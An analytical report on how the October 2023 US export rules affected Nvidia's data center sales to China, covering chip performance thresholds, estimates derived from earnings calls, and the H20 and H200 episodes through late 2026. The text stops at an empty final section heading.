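# Nvidia's China data center revenue after the October 2023 US export rules

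## What did the October 2023 rules stop Nvidia from selling to China?

Nvidia, an American company, designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that most developers use to train and run large AI models. On October 17, 2023, the US government extended its export controls to most of the AI chips Nvidia was then selling to China, one of its largest markets. Nvidia's quarterly disclosures are the main public record of what happened to that business afterwards, so they are a natural source of evidence on whether the controls worked.

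Nvidia's data center revenue comes from sales of AI chips, complete systems built around them, and the networking equipment that connects them. Nvidia reports it separately from revenue from gaming, professional graphics and cars. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), a results filing of November 21, data center revenue for the latest quarter was $14.5 billion out of a total of $18.1 billion. A year earlier, it was $3.8 billion out of $5.9 billion.

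Nvidia's fiscal year (FY) ends on the last Sunday of January and is named for the year in which it ends, so most of FY2024 fell in calendar 2023. The first quarter runs roughly from February to April, the second from May to July, the third from August to October, and the fourth from November to January. Q3 FY2024 ended on October 29, 2023, twelve days after the government announced the new rules, so the first full quarter under them was Q4 FY2024, which ended in January 2024.

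The rules require exporters to get a license before shipping covered products to covered destinations. Licenses come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls. The bureau can approve a sale, but for advanced chips bound for China it generally applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that it starts by assuming it will refuse the application. In its first filing on the 2023 rule, Nvidia (2023) told investors that it might seek licenses for customers but had no assurance of getting any, or of getting a timely answer.

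### The October 2022 rule and the chips that passed it

The 2023 rule tightened one from a year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a license to export advanced AI chips to China. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds at once. Its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800, and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips had to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

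The link-speed test was there because developers train large AI models on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. The chips must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, so slow links leave even fast processors idle. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip since 2020, barely met both thresholds, with a computing score of about 4,990 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 far exceeded both.

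The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both tests, so a chip could avoid it by failing one. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links cut to about 400 gigabytes per second, without slowing the arithmetic that AI training depends on. The rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach the limit, so Nvidia stressed that nobody could program the A800 to exceed it. Fortune (2023) described the 800 series as designed to circumvent the earlier controls, though it would be equally fair to say that the chips complied with them.

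Nvidia's sales to China just before October 2023, the pre-control level used as the baseline for later figures, were already made under the 2022 export controls. It is unclear how much those earlier controls had held back. After watching them for a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips inside them. It gave that finding as a reason for the second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

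### The new thresholds

The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so that slowing the links no longer helped. (In one reply to public comments the bureau wrote that it was retaining the parameter, but the legal text of the new thresholds contains no link speed.) In its place came a measure of how much computing power a chip packs into a given area. The bureau also tidied up the old measure of computing power, which exporters had found ambiguous, and renamed it total processing performance, or TPP:

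TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, the basic operation of a neural network. Data sheets usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the larger number going into the multiplication. Including it makes chips comparable across number formats, since a processor can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. In the bureau's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports several formats, the highest TPP counts.

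Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The area includes only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the ratio by adding older, cheaper circuitry.

| Rule and category | A chip is covered if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | a computing score of 4,800 or more, and link speed of 600 gigabytes per second or more |
| October 2023, upper category (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with performance density of 5.92 or more |
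| October 2023, lower category (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The 2023 change brought the H800 under the rule. Nvidia rates the chip's arithmetic, like the H100's, at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. That was already more than three times the limit in 2022, when only the chip's slow links kept it outside the rule. In 2023 its TPP was enough by itself to restrict it. The density test would also have covered the H800, because its silicon measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 19.5 against a threshold of 5.92.

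The density test was therefore redundant for a chip that large. The bureau included it to close off what it called the workaround of buying a larger number of smaller chips that would be equally powerful in combination. Nvidia's L4 is such a chip. Its TPP is only about 1,940, well short of 4,800, but its area is roughly 294 square millimeters, so its density of about 6.6 puts it in the upper category. Without a density test, a buyer could have matched the TPP of one H800 with about eight L4s and needed no license.

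The rules are less strict for the lower category. Exporters of data center chips in this category can use the bureau's Notified Advanced Computing exception, which requires them to notify the bureau before shipping. US agencies then have 25 days to review the sale and can block it. King (2023), in *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*, reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, made the same distinction between chips that needed a license and chips that needed advance notice.

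A chip with the H800's area falls outside both categories only if its TPP is below 2,400, about 15 percent of the H800's. Nvidia later designed the H20 for China to stay under that limit.

### Which products, which buyers, and from when

By November 2023 Nvidia had listed eight products covered by the new license requirement: the A100, A800, H100, H800, L4, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. Its first filing, on October 17, left out the L4 but described the list as incomplete. The requirement also applies to any system that contains a covered chip, such as Nvidia's DGX and HGX servers.

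Unlike the other restricted products, the RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gamers. The rule exempts products not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeds that level, so it qualifies for the notification procedure instead. Nvidia counts sales of the card as gaming revenue, so any sales it lost in China do not affect data center revenue.

The 2022 rule had concerned China. The 2023 rule added several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because the bureau feared that chips would reach China through them. The bureau said it would generally approve license applications for most of the added countries, but it kept the presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Nvidia disclosed that the newly restricted products had been bringing in about 20–25% of its data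 center revenue, but that figure covered China and the other affected destinations together, so it doesn't give China's share alone.

The rule also required a license for sales to any company with its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters there, wherever the chips were going. A sale to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Beijing internet company needed a license, just as a sale to the head office did. The bureau wrote in the rule that it added this requirement because credible press and other public reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and ran data centers outside China that used such chips. It also asked cloud providers for comments on further rules against remote use.

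All this was due to take effect on November 17, 2023, which would have left Nvidia a month for last shipments. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune, the company had already filled its 2023 orders from China and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early. But on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement was effective immediately for products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), which cited Nvidia's filing the next day, the affected products were the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

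The November date still applied to the other three products because each does not meet one of the notice's two conditions. The L4 and L40 are data center chips, but their TPP is below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 is not a data center product. In the rule itself, the bureau had objected to long lead times, writing that a six-month delay to the 2022 controls would have let buyers in China stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment.

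The notice came six days before the end of Q3 FY2024, and Nvidia reported no meaningful effect on that quarter's revenue. It had customers elsewhere waiting for the same chips. For the following quarter, it expected sales to the affected destinations to "decline significantly", but expected growth in other regions to more than offset the decline.

### What the government said the controls were for

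The declared aims of the rules are military. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to restrict China's "access to advanced computing for its military modernization", and named nuclear weapons development, intelligence gathering and surveillance among the uses it wanted to hinder. The bureau gave the 2023 revisions the same purpose, which was to make it harder still for China to acquire the technology it needed to modernize its armed forces.

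In the bureau's view, AI models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons and make military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate. It therefore focused the 2023 thresholds on training, lowering them to cover chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The bureau did not try to separate military buyers from civilian ones because, it said, China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which pools the two sectors' technology, makes it hard to know where a chip will end up.

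Some commenters on the 2022 rule raised the commercial cost, and one pointed out that American companies often reinvest their China earnings in research. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that trade with China was important and said the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures". It said elsewhere in the rule that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". When a commenter warned that the controls were helping Chinese suppliers, the bureau replied that it knew of the risk. It said the restrictions were meant for "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself, and that it would adjust them as that changed.

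Another commenter quoted Jake Sullivan, then the national security advisor, as saying that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible". The bureau said its controls were consistent with that policy.

By the government's own standard, the controls succeed if China's military, and the AI developers it can draw on, have less advanced computing power than they otherwise would, and if the American lead holds or grows. Cutting Nvidia's revenue is not one of these aims, so its sales are only indirect evidence of whether the controls are working. The thresholds limit the TPP and density of each chip but not the number or price of the permitted chips Nvidia sells. Its revenue from China could therefore recover even if each chip it shipped there had a fraction of the H800's computing power.

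## How far did Nvidia's China data center revenue fall, and did it recover?

In the first full quarter under the October 2023 rules, Nvidia's data center sales to China fell by roughly 60 to 80 percent, to about $1 billion. By early 2025 they were probably back at or above their old level in dollars, though China's share of its data center business was only about half what it had been. Both findings are estimates because Nvidia's executives described the China data center business to investors in percentages or only in words, and what they counted changed over this period.

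### What Nvidia told investors

On November 21, 2023, Nvidia said that sales of the newly restricted products to "China and other affected destinations" made up 20–25% of its data center revenue, which serves as the baseline here. Kress repeated the range on a call with analysts that day. When an analyst asked how much China would still contribute, she said the company did not have good visibility into the size of the effect, even over the long term, according to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Nvidia was seeking licenses with some customers in China and the Middle East, and was developing products that would not need one. She did not expect meaningful revenue from those products before the end of January.

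Three months later, Kress said in Nvidia's *NVDA Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024) that China made up a "mid-single digit percentage" of data center revenue in Q4 FY2024, which usually means about 4–6%. She expected a similar share in the following quarter. Growth had been strong in every other region, and Nvidia had received no licenses for the restricted chips.

Revenue fell partly because Nvidia paused its shipments. On the same call, chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that Nvidia had stopped shipping as soon as the rules came out. It first had to work out what they allowed, and then reconfigure its products so that nobody could undo the limits in software. By February it was sending samples to Chinese customers, and in its annual report Nvidia (2024) described shipments of the substitutes as small. The mid-single-digit share therefore reflects both the restrictions and the gap between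 the old products and their substitutes, so it is a poor guide to how much Nvidia could sell in China under the new rules. Some of the remaining revenue probably came from products outside the rules, such as networking equipment, and from L4 and L40 chips shipped before their license requirement began on November 17.

Kress gave no percentages for the rest of 2024. In May, after a quarter with $22.6 billion in total data center revenue, she said that sales of new products designed for China were growing but that data center revenue there was still "down significantly" from its level before the October 2023 controls, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2024). In August, she said in Nvidia's *NVDA Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2024) that China revenue had grown since the previous quarter and was "a significant contributor" to the $26.3 billion data center total. This time she compared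 China's share of the total, rather than its dollar revenue, with the level before the controls, and said it was still lower. In November, she reported another quarter of growth in China, but its share of the roughly $30.8 billion data center total was still well below its level before the controls.

Huang was more specific on Nvidia's call of February 26, 2025. Melius Research analyst Ben Reitzes asked about the company's growing dependence on the United States and suggested that its forecast implied higher sales to China in the coming quarter. Huang replied that China was "approximately the same percentage as Q4" and as in previous quarters, and "about half of what it was before the export control".

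Huang probably meant that China's share of revenue had halved, since his remarks just before and after the middle one are both about that share. Some press reports said instead that sales had halved, which is how the middle remark can be read on its own. Huang's mention of previous quarters suggests that the share had recovered to about half its old level by the autumn of 2024, if not earlier, and then stayed there.

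### What the 20–25% counted

The November 2023 figure and the later ones measure different things. The 20–25% included the other newly covered countries, which raises it relative to China's actual share, but left out everything Nvidia sold in China that did not need a license, which lowers it. The figures from February 2024 onwards are for China alone and cover all data center products.

The distinction soon disappeared from news coverage. In November 2023, Fortune attributed about a quarter of data center revenue to China "and other areas affected by the curbs". The following February, Fortune (2024) reported that China alone had made up as much as a quarter. Kress had already left out the qualification about restricted products when she answered the analyst in November, though she still included the other countries.

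Nvidia's annual report makes it possible to estimate a baseline for China alone. China's share of data center revenue was 19% in FY2023 and 14% in FY2024, according to Nvidia. The FY2024 figure averages three quarters before the rules took hold with one quarter after, and simple subtraction separates them. Data center revenue was $47.5 billion for the year and $18.4 billion in the last quarter, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. The steps are:

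- China's 14% of $47.5 billion is about $6.7 billion for the year.
- At 4–6% of $18.4 billion, the last quarter accounts for $0.7–1.1 billion of that.
- The remainder, $5.6–5.9 billion, fell in three quarters with total data center revenue of $29.1 billion, so China's share in those quarters was about 20%.

Because the 14% is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 21%. That is close to the bottom of Nvidia's 20–25% range and to the previous year's 19%. Treating the whole 20–25% as China's exaggerates the fall somewhat but doesn't change its general size.

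Huang's phrase "before the export control" could refer to the rules of October 2022 or those of October 2023. China's share was 19% in FY2023, which ran from early 2022 to January 2023 and so included months before and after the earlier rules, and about 20% in the next three quarters. Half is therefore about 10% on either reading, unless China's share was much higher before 2022.

These figures may also understate what Chinese companies bought, both before and after October 2023, because Nvidia at the time assigned revenue to regions by billing location. Nvidia warned in its annual report that the end customer might be somewhere else. If a Taiwanese server maker bought chips and built them into machines for a company in Beijing, the sale could count as Taiwan's. Nvidia later switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, but these figures predate that change.

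### From shares to dollars

Multiplying each share by that quarter's data center revenue gives an estimate in dollars. For the winter of 2024–25, Nvidia (2025) reported data center revenue of $35.6 billion, up 93% from a year earlier. The table shows the calculation with Nvidia's published baseline and with the estimated baseline for China alone, which assumes that China's share in Q3 FY2024 was typical of the three quarters before the rules.

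| Quarter | Data center revenue | Share used | What the share covers | Estimated sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 FY2024 (August–October 2023) | $14.5 billion | 20–25% | Restricted products, China and other affected destinations | $2.9–3.6 billion |
| Q3 FY2024 | $14.5 billion | 18–21% (estimated from annual shares) | All data center products, China alone | $2.6–3.0 billion |
| Q4 FY2024 (November 2023–January 2024) | $18.4 billion | 4–6% ("mid-single digit") | All data center products, China alone | $0.7–1.1 billion |
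| Q4 FY2025 (November 2024–January 2025) | $35.6 billion | 10–12.5% (half of 20–25%) | All data center products, China alone | $3.6–4.5 billion |
| Q4 FY2025 | $35.6 billion | 9–10.5% (half of 18–21%) | All data center products, China alone | $3.2–3.7 billion |

The dollar amounts depend on the choice of baseline, but the size of the recovery hardly does. If China's share halves while the total grows, the change in dollar sales is

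(new share ÷ old share) × (new total ÷ old total) = 0.5 × 2.45 ≈ 1.2

Total data center revenue in Q4 FY2025 was 2.45 times that of Q3 FY2024, so if China's share halved, its dollar sales rose to about 1.2 times their old level, whether the starting share was 18% or 25%. The result depends more on what Huang meant by "about half". If the share fell to 45% of what it was, sales were about 10% higher. At 41% they were level, and at 40% they were very slightly lower. Huang's remark therefore supports only the conclusion that sales were at or above their old level.

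If China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue halved, dollar sales there would return to their earlier level once total quarterly data center revenue doubled to about $29 billion. The total passed that mark in the quarter ending in October 2024. If China's share had already settled at about half its earlier level by then, as Huang's answer implies, dollar sales there recovered within about a year of the rules.

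Sales in the following quarter give some independent support. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, the weaker chip made for China, between late January and April 9, 2025, when the US government restricted it. Kress gave that figure on Nvidia's call in May and said the chip had no market outside China, so all of it should count as China revenue. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q1 strong, continues to ride data center demand* reports total data center revenue of $39.1 billion for the quarter, so the H20 alone made up about 12%.

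That fits the 10–12.5% in the table and is a little above the range based on China alone. The figure is an imperfect check, though, because sales stopped more than two weeks before the quarter ended, which lowers it, and buyers who expected new restrictions may have ordered early, which would raise it. It also leaves out any other data center products Nvidia sold in China. Still, sales of $4.6 billion would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's China business running at half its 2023 level in dollars.

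The recovery looks weaker when measured as a share of Nvidia's data center revenue. Had China kept a 20% share, sales there would have been about $7 billion in Q4 FY2025, roughly twice the estimate. Nvidia had regained its old level of sales in China but missed most of the growth it had elsewhere. How much sales in China would have grown without the controls is a guess, since Chinese demand might not have risen as fast as American demand.

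### Why total revenue grew while China sales fell

Nvidia's total data center revenue rose 27%, from $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion, in the quarter when its China sales fell sharply. The estimates imply that China sales fell by about $1.5–2.3 billion, so sales to the rest of the world must have risen by $5.4–6.2 billion, or about half.

Nvidia could grow that quickly because it had more orders than chips, so chips it could not sell to China went to other customers. The shortage was also one reason the rules had barely affected the previous quarter. In February, according to Nvidia, Huang still expected demand to exceed supply for the rest of the year. When an analyst asked how Nvidia divided its products among competing customers, he said it tried to "allocate fairly". Kress said Nvidia tried to ship products as soon as they came into inventory.

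The switch was easier because the H800 was an H100 with slower links. Nvidia could presumably use much of the silicon, memory and packaging capacity it had planned for H800s to make H100s instead, although finished H800s were less attractive to buyers who could get the full version. Kress had also said in November that Nvidia had increased supply substantially in every quarter of 2023, so the 27% growth came from additional production as well as from chips that would otherwise have gone to China.

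In a simple model with prices held at current levels, losing China reduces Nvidia's sales only if the rest of the world wants less than Nvidia can supply. Suppose Nvidia can supply 100 units a quarter and China wants 25. If the rest of the world wants 110, Nvidia sells 100 with or without China. If the rest of the world wants only 90, Nvidia sells 10 fewer units without China, which is a smaller loss than the 25 units China wanted.

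The accounts for Q4 FY2024 look much more like the case with no loss. In November 2023 Nvidia forecast total revenue of $20 billion for the quarter, including the expected drop in China, and it took in $22.1 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, rose to 76% from 74% the quarter before. Nvidia attributed the increase partly to cheaper components, but there is no sign that it had to cut prices to find new buyers. Unsold goods didn't pile up either, as inventory went from 92 days of sales to 90 over the same period.

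Most of the direct evidence that demand exceeded supply comes from Nvidia's executives, who had a reason to tell investors that demand was strong. But they also had a reason to stress the cost of the controls, because they wanted to keep selling to China, and they still reported almost no short-run cost. In the first few months, the rules probably changed who received Nvidia's chips much more than how many it sold. That result suited a policy meant to preserve an American lead in computing power, because chips barred from China added to the supply available elsewhere.

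Demand elsewhere could not offset lost sales to China indefinitely. As supply catches up with that demand, each lost sale becomes more likely to reduce Nvidia's total revenue. By May 2024, Nvidia was reporting better supply of the H100, though newer chips were still scarce. Its annual report said that the controls had already harmed its competitive position and might harm it further in the long term, and such harm would not show up in a single quarter's revenue. Nvidia could also redirect only the products that other customers wanted. In 2023 it had buyers waiting for nearly everything it could make, but the business it rebuilt in China over the next year depended on the H20, which had no market elsewhere.

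## What did Nvidia sell to China instead, and why did those sales stop?

Nvidia rebuilt its China business around the H20, a chip with fast memory but only about 15% of the H800's computing power. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a license. When it allowed sales again that summer, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip, and sales fell to almost nothing. In 2026 the United States approved exports of the much more powerful H200, but China let in only a limited number, and by November 17 Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

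### How the H20 stayed under the limits

The H20 has the same silicon design as the H800, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Nvidia rates it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 74 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, which gives

TPP = 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's total processing performance is just over 1% below the 2,400 at which the lower licensing category begins. Divided by the chip's area of 814 square millimeters, it gives a performance density of 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put the H20 in that category anyway. Nvidia could therefore ship the H20 without a license or advance notice.

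The thresholds did not limit memory or links between chips, and Nvidia made only small cuts to either. Its specifications for the server versions are below, along with those for the H200, which matters later.

| | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 148 trillion | 990 trillion |
| TPP | about 15,800 | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes |
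| Memory bandwidth, per second | 3.35 terabytes | 4.0 terabytes | 4.8 terabytes |
| Link speed, per second | 400 gigabytes | 900 gigabytes | 900 gigabytes |

With the link-speed test gone, Nvidia could make the H20's links more than twice as fast as the H800's.

Whether the H20 is a weak chip depends on the task, because a processor can be limited by its arithmetic speed or by how fast it fetches data from memory. Dividing the first speed by the second gives the number of operations a chip must do on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy, about 295 for the H800 and 37 for the H20.

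In training, a chip applies each of the model's parameters, the numbers the model learns, to thousands of words at once. This makes arithmetic the bottleneck, so the H20 works at roughly 15% of the H800's speed. Matching 1,000 H800s would take about 6,700 H20s, plus extra servers, electricity and cabling.

Running a finished model is different, because it generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read through the parameters again for each token. A model with 30 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on either chip. Reading it once takes the H20 15 milliseconds and the H800 about 18, while the arithmetic for one token takes the H20 only 0.4 milliseconds. For a single user, the H20 can therefore generate at most about 67 tokens per second, compared with 56 for the H800.

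Operators usually serve many users at once so that the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. The arithmetic then grows with the number of users, and in this simplified case the H20 loses its lead at about 44 users. It is also slower at processing long prompts, which, like training, takes a lot of arithmetic. Even so, the H20 was good for running models, though poor for training them.

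### How much computing power a dollar bought

Reuters reported in early 2024 that Nvidia was pricing the H20 at $12,000–15,000 for Chinese distributors. The best stand-in for the H800's price is the price of the H100, which has the same arithmetic performance. Analysts at the investment bank Raymond James put the H100's price at $25,000–30,000 in 2023.

| Chip | Price | TPP per $1,000 | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 |
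|---|---|---|---|
| H800 (at the H100's price) | $25,000–30,000 | 530–630 | 110–130 gigabytes per second |
| H20 | $12,000–15,000 | 160–200 | 270–330 gigabytes per second |

At these prices, a dollar spent on H20s bought about 25–37% as much computing power as a dollar spent on H800s had. The two would have been equal only if the H800 had cost at least $80,000, so the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact price.

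By early 2025, Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue from China was probably about 1.2 times its level before the controls. But if buyers had moved entirely from H800s to H20s, the chips sold each quarter would have provided only about 30–45% as much computing power as before.

Chinese companies had also bought many A800s before October 2023. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that they had ordered about 100,000 for $1 billion, or $10,000 each. At that price, the A800 provided about 500 units of TPP per $1,000, close to the H800's figure, so including A800s would barely change the estimate. The estimate also ignores networking equipment and complete systems, whose share of sales may have changed.

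By contrast, a dollar spent on H20s bought two to three times as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on H800s, though the gain over the A800 was smaller. The same spending therefore bought much less capacity for training models but probably more for running them.

### The April 2025 license requirement

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing that month, the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also applied to other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not limited either feature.

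Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and Nvidia (2025) reported that the requirement kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion. With those shipments, the H20 would have made up about 17% of data center revenue, not far below China's share of about 20% before October 2023. Nvidia estimated that it would lose about $8.0 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter, which suggests that H20 sales were still growing when the government stopped them, even allowing for early orders.

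The requirement cost Nvidia much more in the short run than the October 2023 rules had, because the company could redirect few of these chips to other customers. It took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory it no longer expected to sell and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. Its adjusted gross margin fell to 61.0%, but would have been 71.3% without the charge.

In the following quarter, which ended in July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China. It sold about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere, so Kress's earlier statement that the chip had no market outside China was slightly too strong. US rules directly caused the lost sales in these months, since Nvidia had the chips and Chinese companies had been buying them until the government intervened.

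### From US licenses to Chinese resistance

The US government reversed its decision within about three months. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licenses for the H20, and they granted the first ones in August. In return, the administration wanted a share of the proceeds. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and settled for 15%. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

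By then the Chinese government had begun to object to Nvidia's chips. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including a possible backdoor that would let outsiders control the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had one. Over the next few weeks, according to press reports, officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

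Kress had said in August that Nvidia might ship $2–5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025 if political conditions allowed, but it sold only about $50 million worth. She told investors that large orders had not come in, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, where local companies were developing their own AI chips.

Chinese policy seems to have been the main obstacle by this point, because Nvidia had licenses for some customers and still received few orders. US policy probably contributed, because the revenue-sharing terms were unsettled and the US government had cut off the H20 in April, which gave buyers reason to doubt that supply would last.

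### How the H200 arrangement worked

Nvidia next tried to sell China a far more capable chip, the H200. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in late 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H800 and has more memory, so it was well inside the upper licensing category. The government kept the thresholds but changed how it treated applications. From January 2026, officials reviewed H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions, instead of starting from a presumption of denial, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

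The government took its share of the money through a 25% tariff, charged when the chips entered the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia, and under the arrangement the chips passed through the United States on their way to China, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In July the department approved three more buyers of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress on July 14 that H200 shipments had begun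 but that the number was "very few".

Reluctance in Washington probably does not explain the small number. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Meanwhile, Beijing was restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on US technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly said in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that the Chinese government would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

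Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips that arrived there legally had already passed the American checks.

### The 2026 sales and the November halt

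Nvidia's first substantial revenue from the arrangement came in Q3 FY2027, which ended on October 25, 2026. Kress said on the November 17 earnings call that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H200. These sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's total data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. China's full share would also include any products that needed no license.

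| Period | H20 and H200 sales to China | Share of data center revenue | Main obstacle to further sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 FY2026 (February–April 2025) | $4.6 billion | 12% | US license requirement from April 9 |
| Q2 FY2026 (May–July 2025) | None | 0% | US license requirement |
| Q3 FY2026 (August–October 2025) | About $50 million | 0.1% | Chinese pressure on buyers |
| November 2025–July 2026 | No H200s delivered by May, very few by mid-July | – | US licensing at first, then Chinese import limits |
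| Q3 FY2027 (August–October 2026) | $2.4 billion | 2% | Chinese import limits |

Chinese customers probably got more computing power for the $2.4 billion than for the $4.6 billion they had spent on H20s in early 2025. Reuters put the H200's price in China at about $27,000 at the end of 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion would have bought about 89,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 1.4 billion. The earlier sales were of 300,000–380,000 H20s, with a combined TPP of only 0.7–0.9 billion.

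At the same price of $27,000 each, the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia recorded. Nvidia may still have owned most of them and so not yet have counted them as sales, or the reported number may be too high.

On the same call, Kress said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast for the current quarter. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, wrote that the forecast left out all Chinese data center revenue, a slightly broader claim than Kress's. Kress was interim chief executive because Huang had resigned the week before. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

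A new US rule had come out the day before, which makes it an obvious possible cause. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely, a gap it had asked for comments on in 2023. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule took effect on November 19. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. About 760 H200s would reach that limit. Data centers that already provide this much to such companies have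 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many US-owned buyers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these five countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect the country's interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

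None of the new rule's main changes listed by Morrison Foerster withdraws permission to sell H200s to approved companies in China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) also described Nvidia as stopping despite earlier US approval. The rule mainly threatens Nvidia's sales to data centers outside China that serve Chinese customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. The licensed sales that Nvidia halted were worth $2.4 billion in their best quarter, or less than $10 billion a year at that rate.

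Beijing's import limits are the more likely cause of the halt, because they were already blocking most deliveries and gave Nvidia little reason to send more chips. Political caution may also have contributed. US scrutiny of Nvidia's China business was growing, and on the day of the call the company announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy.

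## What do the revenue figures show about how well the controls worked?

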